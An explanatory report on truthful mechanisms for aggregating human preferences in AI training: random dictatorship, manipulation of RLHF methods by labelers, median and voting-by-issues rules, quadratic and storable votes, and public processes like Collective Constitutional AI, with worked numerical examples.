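Random dictatorship picks one participant at random and adopts that person's favourite option. A participant's report matters only if they are picked, and then an honest report gets them what they want, so nobody gains by lying. In the original example, where a change is worth +30 to A, -20 to B and -5 to C, the change goes ahead only if A is picked, which happens one time in three. The expected total gain is 1.67, compared with 5 for making the change and 0 for a majority vote, which rejects it.

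Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that every truthful rule for turning people's rankings into probabilities is a lottery over two kinds of rule. These are "unilateral" rules, where only one person can affect the outcome, and "duple" rules, where the outcome always comes from a fixed pair of options.

Adding a small element of chance doesn't help much. Barbera (1977) proved in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* that a rule is either manipulable or dictatorial if it meets a unanimity condition and leaves little to chance.

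Random dictatorship is the only rule that is both truthful and efficient when nobody is indifferent between any two options. *The impossibility of extending random dictatorship to weak preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) shows that no extension of it keeps both properties when people can be indifferent, even under a much weaker standard of truthfulness. This matters for a shared model because most users probably have no preference on most questions, so the person drawn at random would often leave the choice open.

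Lotteries can also miss a good compromise. Suppose each of five labelers has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that labeler and almost nothing to the others, and a sixth response is worth 0.99 to everyone. The sixth response has a total value of 4.95, but random dictatorship never selects it and produces a total of about 1. A duple rule could select it only if the designer had put it in the fixed pair before seeing any reports, which becomes very unlikely with enough possible compromises.

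Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that their limit, 1/k of the best possible welfare with k labelers, also applies to lotteries. Random dictatorship guarantees that share when no response has a negative value for anyone, because each labeler has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite, which is worth at least as much to them as any compromise. With a million labelers, though, the guarantee is only a millionth of the best possible welfare.

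### How RLHF methods let labelers exaggerate

Many training methods avoid this limit on welfare by using the strength of people's preferences, but this makes the methods manipulable. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined two such methods. Pessimistic Social Welfare estimates each labeler's reward function and trains the model to maximise the sum, while MaxMin-RLHF tries to make the worst-off labeler as well off as possible.

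Suppose there are two possible responses, which differ in detail and warmth. (The paper's example has the same numbers but doesn't name the features.)

| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response b | 0.75 | 0 |

The first labeler values a unit of detail at 1 and doesn't care about warmth, and the second values a unit of warmth at 1 and doesn't care about detail. If both are honest, response *a* has a total value of 1 and *b* has 0.75, so Pessimistic Social Welfare trains the model to give *a*. If the first labeler claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, their reported value for *a* drops from 0.5 to 0. The total for *a* is then 0.5, which is less than *b*'s 0.75, so the model gives *b*, and the first labeler gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

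The same lie works on MaxMin-RLHF if the second labeler values detail and warmth at 0.5 each. With honest reports, *a* gives both labelers 0.5, while *b* gives the second only 0.375, so the method picks *a*. After the lie, *a* seems to give the first labeler nothing, so the method picks *b*.

The earlier worst case, in which one strategic labeler destroys nearly all the value of the trained model, depends on the other labelers having mild preferences. With 100 labelers, each of the 99 honest ones puts only 1/99 of the maximum permitted weight on the feature they want, so one labeler who claims the maximum weight on an irrelevant feature can match all of them together. A single liar would do less damage if the honest labelers felt more strongly or if the method capped reported weights at a lower level.

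### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, that applies the median to reward functions. They assume that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the response. Each of the k labelers answers n comparisons, and the method then works as follows:

1. For each labeler, find the weights that make their recorded choices most probable. Statisticians call this a maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
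2. Around each estimate, mark out a region of weights that are also plausible given the labeler's choices. The region shrinks as the labeler answers more comparisons.
3. Pick one set of plausible weights for each labeler and take the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible selection gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Calculate the value of each model the developer could train under whichever plausible median is least favourable to it.
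5. Choose the model with the highest value on this pessimistic calculation.

The guarantee needs a strong assumption about the available models. Each model has an average level of every feature across its responses, and across the available models these averages must fill a box, or hyperrectangle. The developer can then set each feature anywhere in its range without restricting the others.

When the possible feature levels form a box and data is unlimited, the best model has the highest possible level of every feature with a positive median weight and the lowest possible level of every feature with a negative one. Suppose five labelers' weights on warmth are -0.8, -0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The median is 0.2, so the model is as warm as possible. The first labeler can't change this, even by reporting -100. If the method used the mean, which is 0.1, the first labeler could make it negative by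 reporting -1.5.

With an odd number of labelers, the method therefore amounts to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. Labelers have no reason to lie about one feature to influence another, because the features don't compete.

Real features often conflict. Suppose a model can be detailed or brief, but not both, and the developer chooses whichever has the higher median weight.

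| | Weight on detail | Weight on brevity |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler | 1 | 0 |
| Second labeler | 0 | 2 |
| Third labeler | 4 | 3 |
| Median | 1 | 2 |

Honest reports produce a brief model, which is worth nothing to the first labeler. If that labeler reports 3 for detail instead of 1, the median for detail rises to 3 and the model becomes detailed. The median no longer prevents exaggeration because the outcome now depends on the size of the median weights, not only on whether they are positive.

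### How close the median method comes

Even with a box, the method is only approximately truthful when data are limited. A labeler who slightly likes warmth may give such mixed answers that the plausible weights include negative ones. By choosing the warmer response more consistently, this labeler can prevent the method from treating the preference as a dislike. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the most a labeler can gain by misreporting is, with high probability, at most

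```
c · κ_i · √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n )
```

where c is a constant and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound falls by half when the labeler answers four times as many comparisons. The coverage factor κ_i is larger when labeler i's comparisons say little about some of the models that might result. It depends on the questions and not on the answers, so a labeler can't affect it, but a developer can reduce it by asking about a wide range of responses. Asking only about responses similar to those of the best model isn't enough, because a lie might lead to a quite different model.

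Under this method, if labelers have a strategy that is best whatever the others do, it never involves reporting the opposite of their view of a feature. They may still exaggerate how strongly they feel, but this is harmless because it only makes the method less likely to treat a like as a dislike.

A separate bound limits how far the chosen model's average value falls short of the best possible:

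```
c · √( d · log(k/δ) / k )  +  c · κ* · k · √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n )
```

The term on the left comes from using the median instead of the mean. According to the paper, it shrinks as the number of labelers grows, because the median approaches the mean. That is true if people's weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. Suppose 60 percent of people put a weight of -1 on a feature and 40 percent put +2. The mean is +0.2, so the model should have as much of the feature as possible. But the median is -1, even with a million labelers. The method would then always choose the wrong direction, harming a large minority with strong preferences.

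The term on the right comes from errors in estimating each labeler's weights, and here κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best model. This term grows with the number of labelers unless each also answers more comparisons. With 100 labelers, k/√n falls to 0.1 only when each labeler answers a million comparisons. The true error may be much smaller, since the median of a set of numbers can't move by more than the largest error in any of them. Still, the method needs a separate estimate for each person, and few people supply much data. In a dataset of choices between chatbot responses that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse, annotators made 57 comparisons each on average.

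### Summarising a model by its impact

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask how a developer should combine them. They also treat rewards as weighted sums of features, but they measure a model by its effects on people instead of by its parameters. In their framework, each question the model faces in use is a choice between two responses. Let α be the difference between the features of the two responses and P the probability that the model gives the first one. The model's impact is

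```
ψ = average over all questions of  α · (P − 1/2)
```

A participant's welfare, compared with choosing responses by coin flip, is the sum of the participant's weights times the corresponding entries of ψ.

Suppose half the questions offer a choice between a more and a less detailed response, and the other half between a more and a less cautious one. The two responses differ by one unit of detail or caution. Compared with coin flips, a model that gives the detailed response 90 percent of the time and the cautious one 30 percent of the time has an impact of +0.2 on detail and -0.1 on caution. A participant with weights of 2 on detail and 1 on caution gains 0.3, while one with weights of 1 and 4 loses 0.2.

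Two models with the same impact are equally good for every participant, even if their parameters differ. The possible impacts form a convex set, so the average of any two is also possible, or at least a limit of possible ones. Finding the model with the highest total welfare is then a standard problem of maximising a linear function.

### Menus and votes on each question

A mechanism in this framework is truthful exactly when it offers each participant a menu of impacts that depends only on the other participants' reports, and the final outcome gives each participant their favourite impact from their own menu. Participants can't improve their menus by lying, and they get the best item on them by reporting honestly. The truthful mechanisms with payments discussed earlier work the same way, except that each item on the menu has a price.

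Under the median rule, participants can have different menus, but each one's favourite available level is the same. In the bluntness example, the reports are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 10. The participant who wants 5 can get any level between 3 and 4, the one who wants 1 can get any level between 4 and 5, and the one who wants 4 can get any level between 3 and 5. All three like 4 best among the levels they can get.

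Menus give a test for truthfulness, but economists still have no explicit description of every truthful rule for people who compare lotteries by their average value. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a useful family of truthful rules called voting by issues. The developer uses each participant's reported weights to work out which response they would prefer on each question, and counts that as their vote. Any rule can then set the model's probabilities on a question, as long as an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely and a unanimous vote always succeeds. The developer can use a simple majority on some questions and require two thirds on others.

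Voting by issues is truthful because a false vote on a question can only make the participant's preferred response less likely. This assumes that participants value each question separately. Someone who mainly wants the model to be consistent, either always stating doses or always referring people to a pharmacist, might vote against their own preference on one question to match the expected result on another.

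### One model in place of a lottery

Random dictatorship belongs to this family. Drawing a new person for each question gives each response a probability equal to its share of the vote, and drawing one person's ideal model for all questions has the same average impact. The designer can give some people a higher chance of being drawn but has to fix these chances before seeing the reports, whereas Hao and Duan adjust their weights over repeated rounds.

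The simplest way to run the lottery is to train a separate model for each participant and switch between them at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can usually have the same average impact, because some setting of its parameters produces each impact in the interior of the set of possible impacts. It can get close to impacts on the edge of the set but not reach them. The ordinary randomness in the model's responses then serves as the lottery. If 60 percent of participants want the model to state a dose and all questions are of this kind, the model states it 60 percent of the time.

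The single model gives each participant the same average welfare as the lottery and prevents one person from controlling every answer for months. But people who ask about the same dose may get different answers for reasons unrelated to their circumstances. The framework doesn't treat this inconsistency as a loss of welfare.

### When ordinary RLHF is truthful

Developers who train one model on pooled comparisons from labelers may already be using a truthful rule without payments. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if the training questions match the ones the model is later asked, pooled RLHF has the same impact as answering each question by drawing a random labeler and copying that person's choice. If labelers always choose the response they prefer, this is voting by issues and is therefore truthful. If each labeler also has the same share of the data on every question, it is random dictatorship.

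The result changes if honest labelers give mixed answers. Suppose one of 100 labelers slightly prefers short answers and chooses the shorter one 60 percent of the time. Choosing it every time would raise the model's chance of giving a short answer by 0.4 percentage points. Exaggerating a preference always helps the labeler, but the gain is tiny if the labeler already chooses the same way almost every time.

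This explains most of the apparent conflict with Kleine Buening and colleagues. They define an honest labeler as one whose mixed answers reflect the true strength of their preferences, and the methods they criticise use that strength. In the noise-free case, a labeler can report only a direction. A developer could approach the noise-free case by telling labelers to pick whichever response they prefer, however slightly. Always choosing the short answer would then be honest. People with no settled opinion would still give mixed answers.

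The number of available responses also matters. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each question in use has two possible responses, so a participant can't gain by misrepresenting their opinion of a third. Chatbots choose from a vast number. If a developer uses the pooled comparisons to find the best of several responses, the result may resemble a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it. An and Du list this among the voting rules that preference training can apply without the developer intending it.

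Suppose three labelers compare every pair of four responses, and the model gives the response with the most wins. Two labelers rank the responses *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*, and the third ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. Response *b* wins 8 comparisons and *a* wins 7. If the third labeler falsely marks *b* as worse than *c* and *d*, *b* drops to 6 wins and the model gives *a*. The third labeler gets their preferred response by lying, even though all the answers are noise-free.

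Both papers therefore make truthfulness possible by dividing a large decision into two-way choices that don't interact. Kleine Buening and colleagues divide it by feature, and Wojtowicz and colleagues divide it by question. If the division doesn't fit how the model behaves or what people care about, the papers' guarantees no longer hold.

Users who give unpaid feedback also decide how often to rate, which neither model accounts for. A user who rates a hundred answers may have a hundred times the influence of someone who rates one. The proof that pooled RLHF is truthful assumes that the labelers' shares of the data are fixed, so it doesn't cover people who rate more often to gain influence.

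### Losses on four datasets

In the worst case, random dictatorship can lose any proportion of the welfare the best model would achieve. This is consistent with the 1/k guarantee, which applies only when no response has a negative value. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to the coin-flip baseline, so some people's losses can cancel others' gains. Their worst case occurs when a few people strongly want one thing and almost everyone else mildly wants the opposite. The lottery then usually follows the majority, even though the strong preferences of the few outweigh the majority's or nearly do.

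The researchers also estimated the loss on four datasets of real choices, giving every participant an equal chance of being drawn. Participants chose between kidney patients, recipients of donated food, outcomes of trolley problems, or responses from language models. The language-model dataset, Community Alignment, included 2,387 annotators.

| Choices | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost | Accuracy of fitted preferences |
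|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 66 points | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 60 points | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food recipients | 52 points | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The losses are larger where people are more evenly divided. Much of the loss may come from the lottery rather than from ignoring how strongly people care. If everyone cared equally and every question split people 80 to 20, a gap of 60 points, random dictatorship would lose 40 percent of the best possible welfare, because it would follow the minority a fifth of the time. A majority vote on each question would be just as truthful and lose no welfare.

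The estimates of welfare are also uncertain. The researchers fitted weights to each person's choices, and people who chose more consistently got larger weights. The calculation therefore treats consistency as strength of feeling, although a consistent annotator may not care more than an inconsistent one. The fitted preferences for trolley problems correctly predicted only 60.1 percent of held-out choices, which is not much better than guessing.

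Random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than the other methods tested when people's choices were close to noise-free. But in the chatbot data, it still left some annotators worse off than coin flips would have, as did pooled RLHF and the model with the highest total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a developer can set a minimum level of welfare for each participant and then maximise the total. This protects the people who would lose most but somewhat lowers average welfare. Their proofs of truthfulness don't cover this method, and because it adds up reported strengths of preference, participants may again gain by exaggerating.

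### Why strength of preference has a price

With two options and no payments, a truthful rule can't reflect how strongly people feel. Even if the rule uses lotteries, each participant's menu is only a list of probabilities of the change. In the original example, A wants the change, so A picks the highest probability on the list whether the change is worth 1 or 30 to A. With payments, a higher probability can cost more, so A's choice depends on how much the change is worth to A.

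With three or more options, strength of preference can matter in a limited way. A participant might have to choose between a guaranteed compromise and a lottery between their favourite and least favourite options. Their choice shows how good they consider the compromise relative to those two options, but not whether the decision matters more to them than to others, which the developer would need to know to maximise total welfare.

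People with rare but strong preferences bear most of this loss. Suppose a developer is deciding whether its model should add calorie counts to recipes. Out of every 100 users, 99 would each gain 1, and one, who has had an eating disorder, would lose 150. The counts would do more harm than good, but a majority vote would approve them, and under random dictatorship the model would include them 99 percent of the time.

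Voting by issues lets the developer protect this group, for example by requiring 99.5 percent support for calorie counts. Nobody can gain by lying, since the threshold doesn't depend on the votes. But the developer has to know about the group before the vote and decide how much its losses should count, and can't get that information from the votes.

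## Can something other than money serve as the price of influence?

When there are only two options, a truthful rule can take account of how strongly participants feel only if they must give something up to make a strong claim, but it need not be money. They could give up influence over another decision, time, or standing in later rounds. Unpaid users could give up any of these without a payment card.

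Giving up influence reveals less than paying money does. A participant who gives up a say on question 1 to get a bigger say on question 2 shows that question 2 matters more to them than question 1, but not that it matters more to them than to anyone else.

### A quota of strong claims

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) limits how often each participant can claim to care a lot. Suppose two departments share a model and face a long series of yes-or-no decisions about changes to it. Each change is worth -2, -1, 1 or 2 to each department, with equal probability. The developer wants to choose the option with the higher total value and toss a coin when the totals are equal.

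With a single change, a department that mildly wants it would claim +2, so the developer's best option is to hold a vote and toss a coin if the departments disagree. That achieves 86 percent of the possible gain over deciding everything by coin toss. With 100 changes, the developer can require each department to report each of the four values exactly 25 times. The table shows how this affects a department that values one change at 2 and another at 1.

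| Report on the two changes | Chance of getting each | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (honest) | 87.5% and 62.5% | 2.375 |
| 1 and 2 (swapped) | 62.5% and 87.5% | 2.125 |
| 2 and 2 | 87.5% and 87.5% | 2.625 |

The last row shows the profitable lie. The quota rules it out over the whole series because each extra claim of 2 requires reporting a lower value somewhere else. Swapping the two reports is still possible but loses value.

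A department sometimes has to lie to meet the quota, because its true values won't match the expected frequencies exactly. In this example, it would misreport about 7 of 100 changes on average, or 70 of 10,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the loss per decision shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions. Their result covers any efficient decision rule and doesn't require quasilinear utility in money. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a bound in the published 2007 version's definition of approximate truthfulness, but the theorem still holds.

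The designer has to know how often each participant will hold each preference. If the developer assumed that a hospital department would feel strongly about a quarter of all changes, but it feels strongly about half, the department would have to claim indifference to many changes it cares about. Preferences must also be independent across decisions and participants. If a department knows that the other one agrees with it about medicine doses, it can report a mild preference there and save its strong claims for decisions where the two may disagree.

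With three or more participants, the mechanism also checks for collusion. It looks for groups whose reports don't vary independently of other people's and replaces them with random ones. As the number of decisions grows, the most any coalition can gain shrinks towards zero. But patients with the same illness may honestly want the same things, and the check could discard their reports as collusion.

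To protect people who expect to lose, the mechanism can let any participant veto the whole package after seeing it, which restores the status quo on every question. This might suit two departments, but among a million users, someone would almost certainly use the veto.

### Saving votes for later

Casella (2005) proposes a simpler rule in *Storable votes* for committees that meet regularly. Each member gets one vote per meeting and can use it or save it, so a member who saves the first vote has two at the second meeting. The side that casts more votes wins.

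Suppose two people meet twice, and the strength of their preferences is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Casting a vote at the first meeting raises a person's chance of winning there by 25 percentage points, and saving it raises their chance at the second meeting by the same amount. Since their preference at the second meeting will have an average strength of 0.5, each person votes at the first meeting if they care more than 0.5 and saves the vote if they care less. This raises their expected benefit over the two meetings by 12.5 percent compared with ordinary voting, from 75 to 84 percent of the best possible.

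Casella proves that storable votes help two voters for any number of meetings. But with three or five voters and two meetings, they do slightly worse than ordinary votes when preferences are evenly spread. This is because everyone uses all their remaining votes at the last meeting, however little they care. If one of three members has two votes left and the others have one each, that member can tie with the other two combined and win the coin toss without feeling any more strongly than they do. The average benefit is then a sixth lower than under ordinary voting. The problem matters less when there are more meetings or fewer extreme preferences.

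Storable votes aren't strictly truthful, because the best number of votes to cast depends on what others are likely to do. That may not matter much in practice. In laboratory experiments, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) found that people cast more votes when they cared more, and that groups did almost as well as the theory predicted even though people didn't follow the theoretically best strategy. Casella and Gelman (2008) extended the idea to referenda. In *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections*, Casella notes that Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism gets closer to the best outcome as decisions accumulate, but is much more complex.

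### Paying the square

Quadratic voting gives each participant a budget of credits, and the number of credits used on a question is the square of the number of votes cast on it. With 100 credits, a participant can cast 10 votes on one question or 5 votes on each of four (Marginal Revolution, *Quadratic Voting in the Field*, 2019).

Charging the square of the number of votes discourages people from putting everything on their favourite question. Suppose a participant with 100 credits values winning one question at 3 and another at 4, and thinks a vote is equally likely to matter on either. If each vote cost one credit, the participant would spend all 100 on the second question. With quadratic pricing, the best choice is 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second (36 + 64 = 100), in proportion to the values. If a vote were twice as likely to matter on the first question, the best choice would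 be about 8.3 and 5.5. The votes therefore reflect both how much people care and how close they expect the result to be.

Someone who valued the two questions at 300 and 400 would also cast 6 and 8 votes. Equal credits prevent rich participants from buying more influence, but they also hide large differences in what is at stake. In the earlier example, calorie counts in recipes were worth 1 to each of 99 users and −150 to one user who had had an eating disorder. Suppose the developer asks 100 questions and the 99 care equally about all of them, so each casts one vote on every question. The remaining user can put all 100 credits into 10 votes against calorie counts, but still loses by 99 to 10.

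Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives tried quadratic voting in 2019 to decide which bills to fund. Previously, each member had picked 10 or 15 bills, which according to The Colorado Sun produced a "big blob" of bills with similar numbers of votes. BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that 41 lawmakers each received 100 tokens to divide among 107 bills, and that none spent all their tokens on one bill.

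RadicalxChange, an organisation that promotes the method and built the software, says in *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* that five years of pilots consistently produced clear priorities. The results were only advisory, and leaders sometimes kept low-ranked items they considered critical. The pilots show that lawmakers can use the method and find the results informative, but they don't show that lawmakers voted honestly, because nobody compared the votes with what lawmakers privately wanted.

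In January 2024 a Denver judge ruled that the caucus's polls, many of them anonymous, violated the state's open-meetings law. Goodland's *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend money on* describes the process that replaced them. Secret ballots make votes hard to sell, because a buyer can't check how the seller voted, but they also make it harder for the public to hold decision-makers to account. An AI developer might face the same conflict.

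### A currency for food banks

The most successful of these substitutes is an artificial currency for allocating donated food. Feeding America, a US charity, distributes about 300 million pounds of donated food a year to 210 regional food banks. Until 2005 it offered each load to the next food bank in a queue, and sometimes offered potatoes to an Idaho food bank that already had a warehouse full of them. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the currency that replaced the queue.

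Food banks now bid for truckloads with "shares", which they can't exchange for money. Each food bank's budget depends on how many poor people live in its area, so one with rich donors has no advantage. Every night, Feeding America returns the shares spent that day to the food banks in proportion to need. If food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, one that accounts for 2 percent of the need gets 200 of them, whatever it bought.

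The bids revealed preferences that Feeding America had no way of knowing. One pound of cereal sold for as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce, largely because food banks already had plenty of produce from other sources. Prendergast treats the food banks that mostly bought cheaper goods as the ones short of food. They got 66 percent more cheap food and 10 percent more expensive food than under the queue, partly because better-supplied food banks left many of their shares unspent.

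The auctions aren't truthful, because winners spend the full amount they bid, which gives them a reason to bid less than a load is worth to them. Prendergast, who helped design the system, argued for charging the second-highest bid, but the design group preferred a rule that was easier to understand. To address fears that large food banks would dominate, the group let small ones borrow shares and bid jointly, and it chose sealed bids so that no food bank would need staff to watch for last-minute offers.

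Prendergast gives two main reasons why the currency works. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that saves its shares can soon use them. Food banks also expect to take part indefinitely. A chatbot's users, by contrast, may leave next week, and the developer may not ask another question they care about for months.

A truckload also goes to one buyer, while a change to a shared model affects everyone. If ten users want the same change, each can save their points and hope the other nine spend theirs. A pivotal charge in points would remove the incentive to do this for a participant acting alone, but it would have the same weaknesses as VCG with money, including that people who coordinate could gain influence without being charged.

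### Paying in effort

A developer could instead ask participants to put in effort, such as waiting or solving a puzzle. Economists call this money burning, because nobody receives what the participant gives up. *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) examines when the information gained is worth the wasted effort.

In the simplest example, two people want access to a network that can serve only one, and access is worth 10 to the first and 8 to the second. A Vickrey-style auction gives access to the first, who has to burn 8, so their combined gain is only 2. A coin toss wastes nothing and produces an average gain of 9. The auction does better than the coin toss only if one person values access more than three times as much as the other.

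Burning works badly in the original example with A, B and C. If A meets the charge of 25 with effort, the group gains 5 from the change but loses 25 in effort, so it ends up 20 worse off than if the developer had not changed the model.

A large population doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier example of a million people whose stakes vary around $1, burning the pivotal charges would waste about half the benefit of choosing efficiently. If the stakes follow a bell curve centred on zero, a majority vote would secure about 80 percent of that benefit without burning anything.

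Hartline and Roughgarden's general results are more favourable, but they concern auctions of identical items. In these auctions, the best burning mechanism keeps at least a certain fraction of the full value, and that fraction shrinks only in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of participants. *Efficient Money Burning in General Domains* (Fotakis, 2016) analyses a wider range of decisions.

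Their model still assumes quasilinear utility, with burnt effort in place of money. The designer must also know how burdensome a given effort is for each person. An hour's wait may be easy for someone with a free afternoon and very hard for a parent with two jobs. Without that information, the mechanism would favour people with time to spare, much as VCG favours people with money.

### Weight earned by accuracy

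Hao and Duan propose making future influence depend on past accuracy. Their participants are workers, such as drivers who use a navigation app, and the app asks them how likely it is that a road is congested. It combines their answers using a weight for each worker and fine-tunes a language model on the result. Once the true outcome is known, it updates each weight:

```
new weight = old weight × ( 1 − α · (report − outcome)² )
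```

The outcome is 1 if the road was congested and 0 if it was clear, and α is a small positive number. When the app asks several questions in a round, it averages the squared errors. All weights fall over time, but accurate workers' weights fall more slowly, so their share of the total grows.

Suppose a driver thinks there is a 60 percent chance of congestion. An honest report of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24. Reporting 0.8 raises the expected error to 0.28, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.4, so the driver's expected weight is highest with an honest report.

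Other ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage lying. In Hao and Duan's example, a rule sets the weight to 1 for an error of up to 0.2, to 0.5 for an error between 0.2 and 0.5, and to 0 for anything larger. A driver whose honest report would be 0.6 can expect a weight of 0.3 by reporting it, but 0.6 by reporting 0.8.

They measure performance by regret, which is the platform's total squared error minus that of the most accurate single worker. With N workers and T rounds, they prove that the regret of their mechanism is at most

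```
3 · √( T · ln N / 2 )
```

For five workers, the limit is about 60 after 500 rounds, or 0.12 per round, and about 600 after 50,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round. The average shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

The median doesn't have this guarantee. If one worker is always right but most are wrong, its regret can be at least 0.5 in every round, or 250 after 500 rounds. A common statistical method estimates each worker's reliability from how well their answers fit with everyone else's. It can do just as badly because it may give more weight to a mistaken majority, and workers can gain weight by copying that majority. Hedge, another standard reweighting method, gives workers reason to exaggerate, although Hao and Duan don't prove a similar lower bound on its regret.

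The scheme depends on finding out the right answer later. For traffic in California, the app can use delayed data from nearly 40,000 sensors in the road. A few faulty sensors do little harm, because a worker's best report is within 5 percentage points of the truth if the recorded outcome is wrong at most 5 percent of the time.

No sensor can measure how blunt a chatbot should be. Treating the majority's answer as correct would penalise honest minorities, just as a bonus for agreement would. Even a perfect measure of accuracy would be a poor basis for weighing values. In Hao and Duan's simulation, the most accurate of five workers received more than 90 percent of the weight. That is a good result for traffic forecasts, but giving one participant that much say over a model's values would be close to dictatorship.

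The proof also assumes that workers want weight for its own sake. A resident who wants drivers to avoid their street may report congestion anyway and accept a lower weight.

The method could still help with factual parts of feedback, such as whether a stated dose matches the official guidance. A developer could weight pharmacists by their accuracy on such questions and use a different rule to decide whether the model should state doses at all.

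### The four assumptions again

The table compares the substitutes on the four assumptions behind the VCG guarantee.

| Substitute | What participants give up | What the designer must know | Repeated decisions | Coalitions and false accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked decisions | Strong claims elsewhere | How often each preference occurs | Needs many | Checks for collusion; extra accounts get extra quotas |
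| Storable votes | Later votes | The yes-or-no decisions | Needs several; last meeting is a problem | Extra accounts get extra votes |
| Quadratic credits | Votes on other questions | The list of questions | Can work in one round with several questions | Rewards vote swaps and extra accounts |
| Food-bank shares | Later purchases | Each participant's need | Needs a steady flow of goods | Bidders are known; joint bids are allowed |
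| Effort | Time or computation | What effort costs each person | Participants pay each time | Two accounts can avoid a pivotal charge |
| Accuracy weights | Later influence | The correct answers, eventually | Designed for many rounds | A new account can hide a poor record |

Points can stand in for money in a quasilinear model only if they keep their value. Suppose A, B and C each get a yearly budget of points, and the developer runs VCG and charges in points. If everyone expects a point to buy one unit of benefit later in the year, the original example works as it did with money, and A spends 25 points to get the change.

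Now suppose it is the last decision of the year, everyone has 40 points left, and unused points expire. No one gains by saving them, so A reports +40 and B and C each report -40. The change fails, as it would in a majority vote. If A had saved 100 points, A would win even if the change were worth only 1 to A. Letting points carry over removes the yearly deadline, but users who plan to leave still face a last decision.

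A point can also change in value before the deadline. Someone with 5 points left may spend them more carefully than someone with 500, a wealth effect like those that undermine VCG with money. A participant who cares about only one question has no other use for points and will spend them all on it. The developer can also change the value of points by adding popular questions that draw points away from other questions, or by cancelling a decision that people were saving for.

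A different problem is that participants can gain influence by trading votes. Suppose B and C each have 100 quadratic credits, B cares only about medical answers, and C cares only about recipes. Without a trade, each can cast 10 votes on their own question. If they both agree to spend 50 credits on each question, each casts about 7 votes per question, so each question gets about 14 votes. Under storable votes, an even swap like this gains nothing, because a participant gives up no more for a second vote on a question than for the first. Casella points out that traders have to find partners and enforce promises, but members of an organised group may find both easy.

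The quadratic rule rewards false accounts for the same reason. Four accounts with 100 credits each can cast 40 votes on one question, while a single account can cast 10. Even if the developer somehow limited the four accounts to 100 credits in total, they could spend 25 each and cast 20 votes. Storable votes and linked decisions also give more influence to someone with several accounts, but splitting a fixed stock of votes among those accounts gains nothing.

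Under Hao and Duan's scheme, a worker whose weight has fallen to 0.2 could open a new account and start again at 1. The platform could start newcomers at a low weight, but accurate newcomers would then take longer to gain influence. All of these substitutes still require knowing which accounts belong to the same person.

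## What do public participation processes rely on instead?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked roughly a thousand people how their models should behave. Neither company charged participants for influence, in money or in points, and neither used a rule that guarantees that honesty is each participant's best choice. Instead, they controlled who could take part, asked for reasons, favoured views shared by opposing groups, and kept the final decision for themselves.

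### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, which in 2023 was a written list of principles. For each prompt, a grading model decides which of two responses fits a principle better, and Anthropic trains Claude on these judgments. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to write such a list (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

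A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They normally had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant entries, 275 statements remained.

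Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the organisers ranked the statements by their support in both. They worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, and merged these into 75 principles. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

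Every principle counted equally, although Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some probably mattered more to people than others. Participants therefore could not report how much they cared about each one, whether honestly or with exaggeration.

*Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, doesn't report what participants earned. Survey companies usually pay a small fixed reward, much like the attendance stipends discussed earlier. The separate raters who compared the finished models earned at least $15.50 an hour.

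### From grants to the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratically setting rules for AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), one of the winners, Inclusive.AI, let participants spread voting tokens over many statements to show how strongly they felt. People considered voting methods more democratic and fair when they recorded strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say. Another team, Ubuntu-AI, built a platform that pays African creatives for contributing information about their designs and backgrounds.

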